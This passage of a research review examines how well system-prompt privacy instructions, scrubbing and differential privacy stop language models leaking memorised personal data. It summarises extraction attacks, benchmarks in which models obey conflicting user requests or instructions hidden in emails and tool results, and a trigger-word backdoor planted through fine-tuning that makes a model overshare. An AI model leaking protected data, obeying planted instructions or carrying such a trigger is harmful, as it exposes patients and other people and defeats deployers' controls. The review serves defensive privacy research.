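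The evidence on utility is also limited. The rewritten answers were close in meaning to the originals, with a similarity of 96 to 98 percent for GPT-4o mini and 84 to 87 percent for Mistral. But rewriting may remove a detail an analyst needs, such as which software version is vulnerable, and the similarity score would barely change. The checks with GPT-4o mini added 2.28 seconds and about 0.008 cents per query. GPT-4o mini is also a closed model that runs on OpenAI's servers, so a deployer who chooses it as the better guard sends the leaked addresses to OpenAI for redaction.

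## When does a privacy instruction fail?

A privacy instruction makes some outputs less likely but leaves the stored data in place. The instruction therefore fails against people who can remove it, see more than the model's final text, get the model to favour their request over it, or ask often enough.

For example, after fine-tuning, the model gave the four-token name of the invented patient Marta Lindqvist a probability of about 0.41 following the true prefix. Suppose a privacy instruction makes the model almost certain to begin with a refusal, lowering the probability of "Mar" from 0.6 to 0.0006, but the later tokens stay as likely as before once "Mar" has appeared. The full name then has a probability of about 0.0004, so a user who asks once is very unlikely to see it. That probability is still more than a hundred times the 0.000003 from before fine-tuning, so a trace of her record remains.

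### Access that bypasses the instruction

Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave out the instruction, which restores the probability of 0.41. This includes people who download published weights, a partner hospital that receives a copy, a contractor who hosts one or a thief who steals one. Some hosted services have the same weakness because their customers write the system prompt. The operator of such a service has to add the instruction on its own server, where customers can't delete it.

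Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which Furukawa and Oprea used to rank candidate answers. An attacker can do this without the model ever writing the name. If the instruction makes every patient's name 1,000 times less likely, the ranking stays the same, and Marta Lindqvist still comes first even though the model would refuse to name her in a chat window. A real instruction would probably not lower every name's probability equally, so it might change the ranking somewhat. Returning only text prevents this attack. Showing only the few most likely tokens helps less, since Furukawa and Oprea's attack on Gemini worked under such a limit.

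### Requests that conflict with the instruction

Most outsiders can interact with the model only through chat. In that case, the privacy instruction fails if the model puts the user's request ahead of the system prompt. In the intended order of priority, which developers call the instruction hierarchy, the system prompt comes first, then the user, then any text the model reads in documents or tool results.

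Early chat models often did not respect this order. Li, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-PBE*, tested five defensive instructions on OpenAI's GPT-4. The secret was the system prompt itself, which they took from a public collection and tried to make the model reveal. One instruction called the text top secret, and another forbade the model to repeat it even if the user insisted. They scored how closely the output matched the hidden prompt from 0 to 100, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Without a defence, the attacks recovered 80.7 percent of the hidden prompts with a score above 90. With the five instructions, the share was between 79.3 and 80.7 percent. The share of near-perfect copies, with a score above 99.9, fell from 38.0 percent to between 34.0 and 37.7 percent.

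The scoring was strict because it counted only the most successful of several attacks on each hidden prompt, so an instruction that stopped all but one of them would appear useless. That is reasonable if the attacker can try several requests. However, the secret was in the model's context, not its weights, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

The same study found that Llama 2 70B revealed more hidden prompts than Llama 2 7B (83.0 percent against 56.7 percent). It suggests that this is because larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Better instruction-following helps a deployer only if the model also prioritises the deployer's instructions over the attacker's.

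Newer models follow the system prompt much more often when a user's request conflicts with it, but they differ widely. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 scenarios with such a conflict. On average, the models kept to the system prompt's rule 84.6 percent of the time. They passed 96.6 percent of the control scenarios, where the request and the rule were compatible, so most failures came from the conflict rather than a general inability to follow the rule.

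Some rules forbid the model to disclose certain data or a tool's output. The table gives results for these disclosure rules separately. The last two columns cover a subset of 99 scenarios of all kinds in which the user directly asks the model to break the rule.

| Model | All rules | Disclosure rules | Plain wording | Firmer wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 95.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
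| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 96.0% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 68.5% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.8% | 78.7% | 85.2% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 56.0% | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 93.2% |

A model's overall score poorly predicts how well it follows disclosure rules. Grok 4.20 followed formatting rules 98.2 percent of the time but broke almost a third of the disclosure rules. Models with public weights did worse on average than closed ones, but one of them, Gemma 4 31B, had the best disclosure score in the table.

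Wording mattered far more than it did for GPT-4. Average compliance rose by 14.9 percentage points with a firmer version of each rule, which tells the model to ignore attempts to override it and rules out loopholes such as giving the answer in encoded form. A still stricter version, which also prescribed how the model should refuse, scored only 85.0 percent. A model that kept the secret but refused in the wrong way also failed, so this score does not show that more secrets leaked.

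Models followed the privacy instruction slightly less often when requests were indirect. Average compliance was 85.8 percent when the user openly asked the model to break the rule and 83.1 percent when an ordinary-looking task would have the same effect. Grok 4.20's compliance fell from 96.3 to 86.3 percent. In a hospital, an indirect request might be to draft a letter to a named patient. Such a letter would normally include the patient's address, so the model has to identify that an innocent task requires data it should withhold.

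The conflicting instruction can also come from a document, in which case the user may be the victim. McCauley and colleagues hid instructions in emails, web pages and other tool results. On average, the models resisted attempts to make them disclose data 80.3 percent of the time, from 2.1 percent for Qwen 3 235B to 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a detailed warning about hidden instructions to the system prompt helped some models much more than others. Across all kinds of hidden instruction, it raised the rate at which Grok 4.20 resisted from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite improved only from 31.6 to 35.2 percent.

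Each of these scenarios has a single user message, and none involves personal data that the model memorised in fine-tuning. Developers have since released newer models, but many organisations fine-tune small open models, some of which give the system prompt very little priority.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight open models opposing rules in the system prompt and the user's message, such as one to answer in JSON (a data format) and one to answer in plain prose. Every model followed at least 94 percent of the rules when there was no conflict. When the rules conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10 to 96 percent.

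The 10 percent figure is for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the organisers of the LLM Privacy Challenge fine-tuned. As a control, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both rules in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B then followed the first rule 29 percentage points more often than when that rule was in the system prompt. Jailbreak-style user messages cut its compliance with the system prompt to 2 percent or less. A more authoritative system prompt had almost no effect on Llama's compliance, but it raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

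This is consistent with the low leakage that Mitsubishi Electric reported for its combined defence on Llama 3.1 8B. The true-prefix attack supplies a fragment of text and does not tell the model to disregard its instructions. An attacker who added that conflicting instruction might extract more data. However, Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested only instructions about format, wording and style. A model might follow a privacy rule more reliably than a rule about bullet points, because developers also train models to refuse harmful requests.

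Training can make a model follow the instruction hierarchy more reliably. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions, including new attacks generated during training. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and OpenAI reports a rise from 0.84 to 0.95 on an internal test of conflicts between system and user instructions. The retrained model was slightly less appealing in ordinary conversation, with its win rate against an older model, o1, falling from 0.71 to 0.66. How well a privacy instruction works therefore depends partly on training that the deployer may not control.

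### Small leak rates and many queries

GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fail on disclosure rules 4 or 5 percent of the time, which would be acceptable for a formatting rule but is high for a secret that an attacker can request repeatedly. If each query has the same independent chance $p$ of revealing the item, the chance of at least one leak in $n$ queries is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 0.06 percent, that chance is about 6 percent for 100 queries, 45 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 5,000.

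The 0.06 percent is an illustrative value. It matches the share of items that leaked under the Mitsubishi Electric defence, which is not the same as the chance of a leak per query. If every item has a 0.06 percent chance of leaking on each query, 1,000 queries per item will expose about 45 percent of all items. If 6 items in 10,000 always leak and the others never do, 1,000 queries per item will expose the same 6 items as one query per item. Real models probably fall between these extremes. Because the formula's curve flattens as $p$ grows, any variation in $p$ between items brings the average below 45 percent.

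Independence can fail in other ways too. Repeating a query gains nothing under greedy decoding, and an operator may notice many similar requests and block the account. But an attacker can vary the wording, and some wordings may be much more likely to succeed than others, so 45 percent is not an upper limit.

In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeating and rewording a query helps to extract personal data held in a model's weights. They tried to extract the email addresses of 308 people in the Enron corpus, each with a different domain. In one attack, they knew only the person's name. They asked for the address in four ways and sampled 64 answers to each, making 256 queries per person. The table compares the most successful single query with all 256.

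| Model | Best single query | 256 queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, original training only | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| GPT-J 6B, fine-tuned on Enron emails | 20.8% | 58.1% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on Enron emails | 10.7% | 30.2% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on scrubbed Enron emails | 3.5% | 17.2% |

For the original GPT-J, recovery rose more than fivefold, but it would have risen far more if everyone were equally exposed. A 2.6 percent chance on every query would have revealed nearly all the addresses after 256 queries. The chance must therefore differ greatly between people, with some addresses revealed after a few attempts and most still hidden after hundreds.

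Scrubbing did not stop repeated queries from revealing more addresses. With one query, the scrubbed LLaMA model revealed about a third as many addresses as the unscrubbed one, but with 256 queries it revealed more than half as many. The figures do not show whether the scrubbing software had missed these addresses, LLaMA had learned them in its original training, or the model had guessed them correctly.

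An attacker who knew the text before each address did better still, recovering 39.0 percent of the addresses from the original GPT-J in 256 queries, up from 15.6 percent with the best single query. Nakka and colleagues also used the addresses they had already recovered to refine their attack, a method that required access to the weights. Over ten rounds, the average recovery rate rose from between 4 and 7 percent, depending on the wording, to between 8 and 10.5 percent. Queries about one person can therefore raise the risk for another, which the simple formula ignores.

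Like Recall@50, these rates overstate the attacker's success, because a single correct address among the answers counts as a success. The attacks also used no system prompt, and the models were base models, which continue text and have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. A chat model would leak less even before a privacy instruction was added, perhaps much less. Still, the results show that testing each person only once can badly underestimate what a patient attacker would find.

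For a deployer, it matters whether the instruction makes a leak unlikely or practically impossible. If each query has a probability $p$ of extracting an item, an attacker needs about $3/p$ independent queries for a 95 percent chance of getting it. At a $p$ of 0.06 percent, that is about 5,000 queries, which a script could send in an afternoon. At one in a billion, it is about 3 billion queries. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an extreme case: at a probability of $10^{-21}$, an attacker sending 1,000 queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe. Calling such data extractable by sampling would be misleading, even if the model has memorised it.

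Repeated testing can miss a rare leak. If a tester makes 500 independent attempts and sees no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A deployer who can see token probabilities can instead calculate the chance of a leak directly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposes scoring extraction by the chance of success over many queries, and shows that one query is enough to approximate this closely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Llama 1 30B had a 35.2 percent chance of reproducing a quotation on each attempt, so the chance of reproducing it at least once in ten independent attempts is about 99 percent.

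A deployer could apply this method to a privacy instruction by calculating $p$ for each record with and without the instruction in the prompt. For Marta Lindqvist, $p$ would fall from 0.41 to 0.0004, but about 7,500 attempts would probably still be enough to extract her name. The calculation covers only one prefix and one exact wording of the answer, so the deployer would need to repeat it with other requests.

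### Anonymity under EU data protection law

European regulators also assess models by how likely extraction is. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, set out its approach in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if, for every person in the data, there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and of someone obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The EDPB says regulators should consider all the means that the deployer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A privacy instruction can help only with queries. The EDPB notes that measures aimed at a model's outputs may make these leaks less likely without reducing the risk from people who have direct access to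 the model. It allows less demanding tests for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, so an instruction could count for more in an internal system. But the deployer would still need evidence that the instruction works, and the EDPB treats a successful test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

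## Does fine-tuning make a model less willing to follow a privacy instruction?

A deployer who has tested a privacy instruction on a general chat model can't assume it will work equally well after the model is fine-tuned. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that fine-tuning can make a model less inclined to withhold personal data, even when the training examples look harmless. However, these experiments measure the model's own judgement or its refusals, not whether it obeys an explicit privacy instruction.

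Fine-tuning can increase leakage in two ways. It can put more personal data within an attacker's reach, as Furukawa and Oprea measured, and it can make the model withhold less of that data. Li and colleagues also treat these as separate risks. If $r$ is the share of personal data that an attack recovers when there is no instruction, and $w$ is the share of that recoverable data that the model fails to withhold once the instruction is in place, then

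$$\text{leakage} = r \times w$$

Suppose, for illustration, that fine-tuning raises $r$ from 4 to 10 percent and $w$ from 5 to 20 percent. Leakage rises from 0.2 to 2 percent, or from 20 to 200 items in a dataset of 10,000. The increase in $r$ alone would have raised it to 0.5 percent, and the increase in $w$ alone to 0.8 percent. A tester can separate the two effects by running the same attack with and without the instruction, both before and after fine-tuning.

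### Oversharing from the context

In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning affects whether Llama 3 8B and five OpenAI models released between 2023 and 2025 withhold personal data. All the personal data was in the models' context, not their weights. The researchers measured contextual privacy, the ability to judge whether information is appropriate to share with a given recipient for a given purpose. In one scenario, a bank manager asks an assistant to send his son some insights on savings for a school project. The assistant finds a customer's balance in the manager's notes and should leave it out.

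For the main experiment, Goel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two answers that completed the task. The "control" answer asked permission before using emails, files or other sources that the user had not mentioned, while the "helpful" answer used them without asking. When a user asks about their last appointment, for example, both answers give the doctor, date and time, but the helpful one also mentions noticing the user's back pain and finding articles about it. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on the helpful answers and another on the control answers.

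Goel and colleagues then used two existing benchmarks, neither of which resembles the office tasks. In PrivacyLens, which has 493 scenarios, the model reads a request and a log of what the assistant has looked up so far, then answers yes or no to whether the message may include a certain item. In the 100 CIMemories scenarios they used, the model gets a user profile of about a hundred facts and is asked to write something, such as an email to a landlord. Another model then checks the text for facts that don't belong there.

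The reported changes in accuracy are relative to the accuracy before fine-tuning. On average, fine-tuning on the helpful data reduced accuracy by 70.2 percent on PrivacyLens and by 15 percent on CIMemories. The table shows the absolute accuracy on PrivacyLens.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After control data | After helpful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.18% | 82.59% | 1.56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.08% | 91.08% | 5.59% |
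| GPT-4o | 95.33% | 79.25% | 11.85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.36% | 62.04% | 24.64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.48% | 65.77% | 39.58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.54% | 82.01% | 50.51% |

The paper reports a drop of under 1.5 percent after fine-tuning on the control data, but its absolute scores imply a larger one. GPT-4o lost 17 percent of its accuracy, and the six models lost about 7.5 percent on average. Fine-tuning on cautious answers may therefore also have weakened privacy a little, though far less than fine-tuning on helpful answers did.

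Random guessing would be right about half the time, so GPT-4o mini's score of 1.56 percent means that it approved sharing in almost every scenario. It may have lost the ability to recognise what is private, or it may have learned to say yes. Testing it on scenarios in which sharing is appropriate would help to distinguish these explanations. CIMemories avoids this problem because the model writes the message itself, and its much smaller drop of 15 percent may be a better guide to how often a deployed assistant would overshare.

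The leaks in CIMemories are also less blatant. In one example, GPT-4.1 had to ask a team lead for a different project on behalf of a user whose profile mentioned a suspended professional licence. The original model mentioned changes in the user's work schedule, while the helpful version mentioned "the licensing situation". About three quarters of GPT-4.1's leaks involved details the task did not require, most often a home address. The rest disclosed too much medical or legal information.

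Goel and colleagues describe the helpful data as benign and free of explicit privacy violations. However, in the prompt they used to generate it, they call these answers "degraded" and ask for responses that cross boundaries while appearing helpful. The experiment therefore shows that a model can generalise from mild oversharing in office tasks to serious oversharing elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model worse at protecting privacy.

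### Ordinary training data

Better evidence on that point comes from datasets that Goel and colleagues did not write for the purpose. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples each of empathetic conversations and customer-support exchanges. They also tried versions of the empathetic conversations with an invented user profile added, which the answers never misused. Finally, they tried programming solutions with extra statements that print the program's internal variables. The table gives the relative change in PrivacyLens accuracy.

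| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with demographic details | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | −28.5% | −24.2% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, caused a change of only 1.7 percent, so fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Goel and colleagues think the harmful datasets teach a model to treat anything in its context as available for use. That would explain the result for code, which contains no social interaction. It would also be a problem for a hospital, whose training examples would usually put a patient's details in the context and reward the model for using them.

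Standard checks would not have revealed the problem. After training on empathetic or customer-support data, the models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out malicious tasks, changed by at most 2 percent. Their scores on a common-sense knowledge test stayed the same or improved.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found a similarly narrow effect in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 1,000 questions and answers in which keeping or sharing data was the right advice, such as making research data available to other scientists. They then asked about cases that call for caution, such as a mobile app's user data. Another language model rated 0.2 to 2.4 percent of the answers as misaligned before training and 11.9 to 31.2 percent after it, while scores on general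 alignment tests barely changed.

Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it, so the models were not just reacting to familiar words. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help, but adding good answers to questions about user privacy did. The study supports the idea that data-sharing habits spread from one setting to another, but it does not measure leakage, because the models were giving advice about data rather than disclosing anyone's details.

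### Changes in the weights

Goel and colleagues found no statistically significant drop on either benchmark when they put 32, 64, 128 or 256 examples of very proactive assistance that overshares in the prompt, without changing the weights. This suggests that the effect of fine-tuning depends on changes to the weights.

They looked for those changes in Llama 3 8B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A technique called the logit lens converts the activations at any layer into token probabilities, as though the model had to answer at that point. Across 50 PrivacyLens scenarios, the original model showed no clear preference in its early layers and favoured withholding near the end. The version fine-tuned on helpful data stayed close to neutral through most of its layers, then favoured sharing in the last few.

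A second analysis compared the directions that separate private from leaky answers. For layer $\ell$, Goel and colleagues averaged the activations $h^\ell$ over each kind of answer and took the difference,

$$v^\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[h^\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{leaky}}[h^\ell]$$

They computed this vector before and after fine-tuning and measured the cosine similarity of the two versions, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The similarity fell sharply in the late layers and reached −0.75 in the last one. An equivalent vector for common-sense questions hardly changed, which fits the stable scores on general tests. These results come from one model and 50 scenarios, so the exact layers may differ for other models or scenarios.

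They also used the same vector to find harmful training examples. They scored each example $i$ by the dot product of its activations with the vector, $s_i = \langle h_i^\ell, v^\ell \rangle$. The lowest-scoring examples were mainly conversations in which users described their feelings or experiences at length and the assistant responded with sympathy. Brief, businesslike exchanges scored higher, even if they contained personal facts. Removing the lowest-scoring 10 percent of the empathetic conversations reduced the loss on PrivacyLens from 24.3 to 14.9 percent in GPT-4o mini and from 20.4 to 11.1 percent in GPT-4.1 mini.

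Mixing in cautious examples was less effective. When these control answers made up a quarter of the training data, GPT-4o mini lost 82.0 percent of its accuracy instead of 98.1 percent. When they made up half, it still lost 65.0 percent, which left its accuracy at about 29 percent. Adding some privacy-conscious examples to an otherwise careless dataset is therefore unlikely to cancel out the effect of the rest.

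Models can also learn to overshare only under certain conditions. Goel and colleagues trained some models to give the helpful kind of answer when the user's message began with a trigger word, and the control kind otherwise. On PrivacyLens, these models protected privacy normally without the trigger but leaked more with it. A saboteur could exploit this, and a tester who did not know the trigger would not notice the problem.

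Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test a privacy instruction as a remedy. The closest wording, "a helpful and privacy-conscious assistant", appears in a prompt for generating the reference labels, not in one for the fine-tuned models, so the results show how those models behave without a privacy instruction. A clear rule might restore much of the lost caution, or the models might ignore it. Bakman and colleagues offer some reason for optimism, because a few examples of good answers in the prompt substantially reduced the bad advice from their fine-tuned models. Those models still responded to guidance at run time, but worked examples give a model more information than a one-line instruction does.

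### Withholding data in the weights

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, tested whether models leak personal data learned in their original training. They prompted Llama 2 models with up to 200 tokens of the text preceding an email address in the Enron corpus. They report how often the model refused to give any address, and a leakage rate that averages three figures: how often it produced the full address, the part before the @ sign, and the domain. The table shows results for the chat versions with 200 tokens of context, before and after fine-tuning on maths or programming tasks.

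| Model | Refusals | Leakage rate | Full address correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 77.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| after maths | 33.62% | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| after programming | 59.39% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 58.09% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| after maths | 36.04% | 0.71% | 0.30% |
| after programming | 46.13% | 0.08% | 0.00% |

Maths and programming tasks presumably contain no Enron addresses, so the models can't have learned new ones from them. More likely, fine-tuning weakened their tendency to withhold addresses they had already memorised. The drop in refusals accounts for only part of the change. In the 13B model, the share of prompts that did not end in a refusal grew about one and a half times after maths training, while the leakage rate grew more than thirtyfold. The original chat model may often have avoided giving an address without formally refusing, for example by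 replying to the email instead of continuing it.

The leakage is still small, well below the 1.5 to 4 percent that Asante and colleagues report for Llama 2 base models. It is unclear whether fine-tuning raises leakage in the base models, because the paper's tables give the same figures for the original models in one place and for the maths-trained models in another.

Asante and colleagues also gave models personal details during a conversation and later asked for them back. In one version of the test, the prompt included examples of an assistant refusing such requests. Fine-tuning then increased leakage in some models and reduced it in others. This result is relevant to privacy instructions because the refusal examples are also meant to protect the data through the prompt alone.

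In *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuning on maths problems had almost no effect on how OpenAI's models handled data in their context, but maths training more than halved refusals in Llama 2 Chat 7B when the data was in the weights. A deployer therefore can't assume that a dataset is safe for one model because it did no harm to another. Refusals and leakage also don't always change together, as Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 showed.

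Fine-tuning on real personal data may both increase memorisation and weaken refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. They trained some models with the personal data left in and others with it removed. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, the average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6 percent to single digits after fine-tuning. The damage was worst in the models trained with personal data, and more than 10 percent of their responses were harmful and also leaked personal data.

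The models trained on personal data also included identifiers in their answers to philosophical questions. These questions do not require customer details, so the identifiers must have come from the weights, whether the model had memorised them or made them up in the style of its training data. Swapping the speakers' roles in the training data reduced this leakage somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals.

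The collapse in refusals contrasts with the stable AgentHarm scores in *Privacy Collapse*. The two studies used different models, training data and safety tests, and any of these could explain the difference. Small open models may lose more of their safety training during fine-tuning. Organisations with private records often choose these models because they are the easiest to run on their own servers.

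### Keeping the instruction out of the training prompts

A deployer also has to decide whether to include the system prompt during fine-tuning. Deployers usually train with the prompt they will use at deployment, because models generally do best on inputs that resemble their training data. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that this can backfire for safety prompts. They recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it only at deployment.

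Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, with and without a system prompt from Meta that tells the model to be helpful while staying safe. They then sent it 400 harmful requests and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst harm rating.

| Fine-tuning | Harmful answers without safety prompt | Harmful answers with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Without the safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
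| With the safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

The model trained with the safety prompt was more dangerous when the prompt was present than when it was absent. A plausible explanation is that the model came to associate the prompt with compliance, because it saw the prompt before thousands of ordinary questions and learned to answer them all. The prompt would then act like the trigger word in *Privacy Collapse*, except that the deployer would have created it by accident. Lyu and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism well. Using a differently worded safety prompt at deployment did not fully solve the problem.

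Following the recommendation reduced usefulness only slightly. Accuracy on the maths problems was 30.00 percent, compared with 33.51 percent for the model that used the safety prompt throughout. The recommendation also reduced harmful answers in GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 27.00 to 4.50 percent, and in Llama 2 trained on medical conversations, from 3.75 to 1.50 percent.

Adding 2,483 examples of refusals to the maths data reduced harmful answers to similar requests to nearly zero in most set-ups. The examples worked less well on harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The model trained and deployed with the safety prompt still gave harmful answers to 12 percent of these, compared with 4 percent for the model that had the prompt only at deployment.

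These experiments concern dangerous requests, not personal data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists the recommendation as a safety defence. There appears to be no published test of it with a privacy instruction, though the case for it could be even stronger for such instructions. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on letters that name patients, and began every example with an instruction never to name them, each letter would teach the model to disregard the instruction.

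The hospital could check this by repeating the comparison in the table, using its own privacy instruction and replacing the harmful requests with a true-prefix attack. It would also need a neutral system prompt as a control, because memorised text may be harder to recover whenever the prompt differs from the one used in training.

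## How much do scrubbing, differential privacy and unlearning reduce leakage?

Scrubbing, differential privacy and unlearning act before the model reads any prompt, so a prompt cannot switch them off as it can a privacy instruction. An attacker who controls the prompt can still extract whatever data these methods leave in the weights, which ranges from almost none to nearly all of it, depending on the method and the kind of secret. The leakage rates below are all for data in the weights, and none of the experiments used a privacy instruction.

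### Scrubbing

Scrubbing uses a named-entity recogniser, a model that labels names, places, dates and so on in text, to find personal data. Software then replaces whatever the recogniser labelled. The invented hospital record would end "Patient: [NAME], born [DATE]". If scrubbing removes every mention of Marta Lindqvist, fine-tuning does not raise the probability of her name, which stays near 0.000003 whatever the attacker types.

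Scrubbing methods differ in how much information their replacements preserve. Lukas and colleagues used the same mask for everything, which removes the most information. A label such as [NAME] keeps the type of the missing item. Giving each person a consistent code also keeps the links between records, so the model can learn that two letters concern the same patient. However, an attacker can use those links to work out who the patient is.

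Detectors miss some personal data. Lukas and colleagues cite recall (the share of real items that a detector finds) of 97 percent for names and 80 percent for care unit numbers in clinical text. If each mention of a name has an independent 3 percent chance of being missed, a patient mentioned ten times has a 26 percent chance of appearing unmasked at least once. The errors are probably not independent, because a detector that misses an unusual surname once may miss it in every letter. Repeated items are also often the easiest to extract from a model.

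Furukawa and Oprea measured these errors by running Presidio, an open-source scrubber from Microsoft, on their medical and legal conversations. The table gives the medical results and counts an item as found if Presidio masked it under any label. The results for these types were the same on the legal data.

| Type of data | Real items masked | Masked items that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
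| Phone numbers | 99% | 99% |
| Names | 100% | 69% |
| Locations | 62% | 56% |
| Dates | 100% | 13% |

Email addresses have a fixed format, so software finds them easily. Locations come as cities, street names or full addresses, and more than a third of them stayed in the training data after scrubbing. The scrubber also masked medication quantities and postcodes because they looked like dates.

The missed locations matter because models memorise locations readily. In *LLM-PBE* (2024), Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for four epochs on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, then ran a true-prefix attack, counting only items that appeared once. Fine-tuning raised extraction from 2.6 to 19.2 percent for locations, from 0.81 to 10.4 percent for names and from 0.30 to 6.7 percent for dates. Locations near the end of a passage leaked most, at 24.4 percent, against 7.7 percent near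 the start. Some of the extracted locations could be guesses, since a case often mentions the country, but the original model got far fewer right from the same clues.

Even a perfect detector would leave clues to people's identities. Lukas and colleagues note that publicly available recognisers do not tag descriptions of someone's appearance, and they cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postcode together identify 63 to 87 percent of the US population. Repeated queries still extracted email addresses from Nakka and colleagues' scrubbed LLaMA model.

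Scrubbing takes little computing time. Li and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds to scrub a record, compared with 0.59 seconds to train on it. The larger drawback is that scrubbing makes models worse at tasks that need personal data. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned models on scrubbed and unscrubbed versions of the same conversations, then gave them tasks such as editing a user's email or finding a nearby clinic from a supplied list. The model trained on scrubbed data sometimes wrote a placeholder such as PERSON or DATE_TIME where the user needed a real name or date, because it had learned from the training data that answers contain placeholders. It answered without them on only 64.3 percent of the medical turns and 84.8 percent of the legal ones, while the model trained on unscrubbed data never used them.

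This barely affected standard measures. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, rose only from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal data. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A hospital that wants its model to draft letters would need to test the letters it writes.

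### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does not require anyone to find the personal data first. Its definition compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes $O$,

$$\Pr(M(D) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr(M(D') \in O) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means one record can change the result less, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee also covers anything someone later does with the model, provided they do not use the private data again. $O$ can therefore be the event that an attacker's prompt makes the trained model output "Marta Lindqvist", whatever that prompt contains.

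Suppose a model trained without a woman's record would output her name with a probability of 0.000003, and $\delta$ is 0.00001. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$, adding her record can raise that probability to at most about 0.00002. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the multiplier $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, and the limit rises to about 0.009.

The limit for $\varepsilon = 8$ gives little protection against an attacker who can sample many answers. Over 1,000 sampled answers, a model that had never seen the record would have about a 0.3 percent chance of producing her name. The limit for a model trained on the record is 2,981 times that, which is more than 100 percent, so the guarantee excludes nothing. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit for the same attack would still be below 1 percent. Many experiments use $\varepsilon = 8$, and the protection they find is mostly an observed result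 rather than a mathematical guarantee.

The usual training method is called DP-SGD. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of records, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment to the weights. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record, shrinks any that is longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

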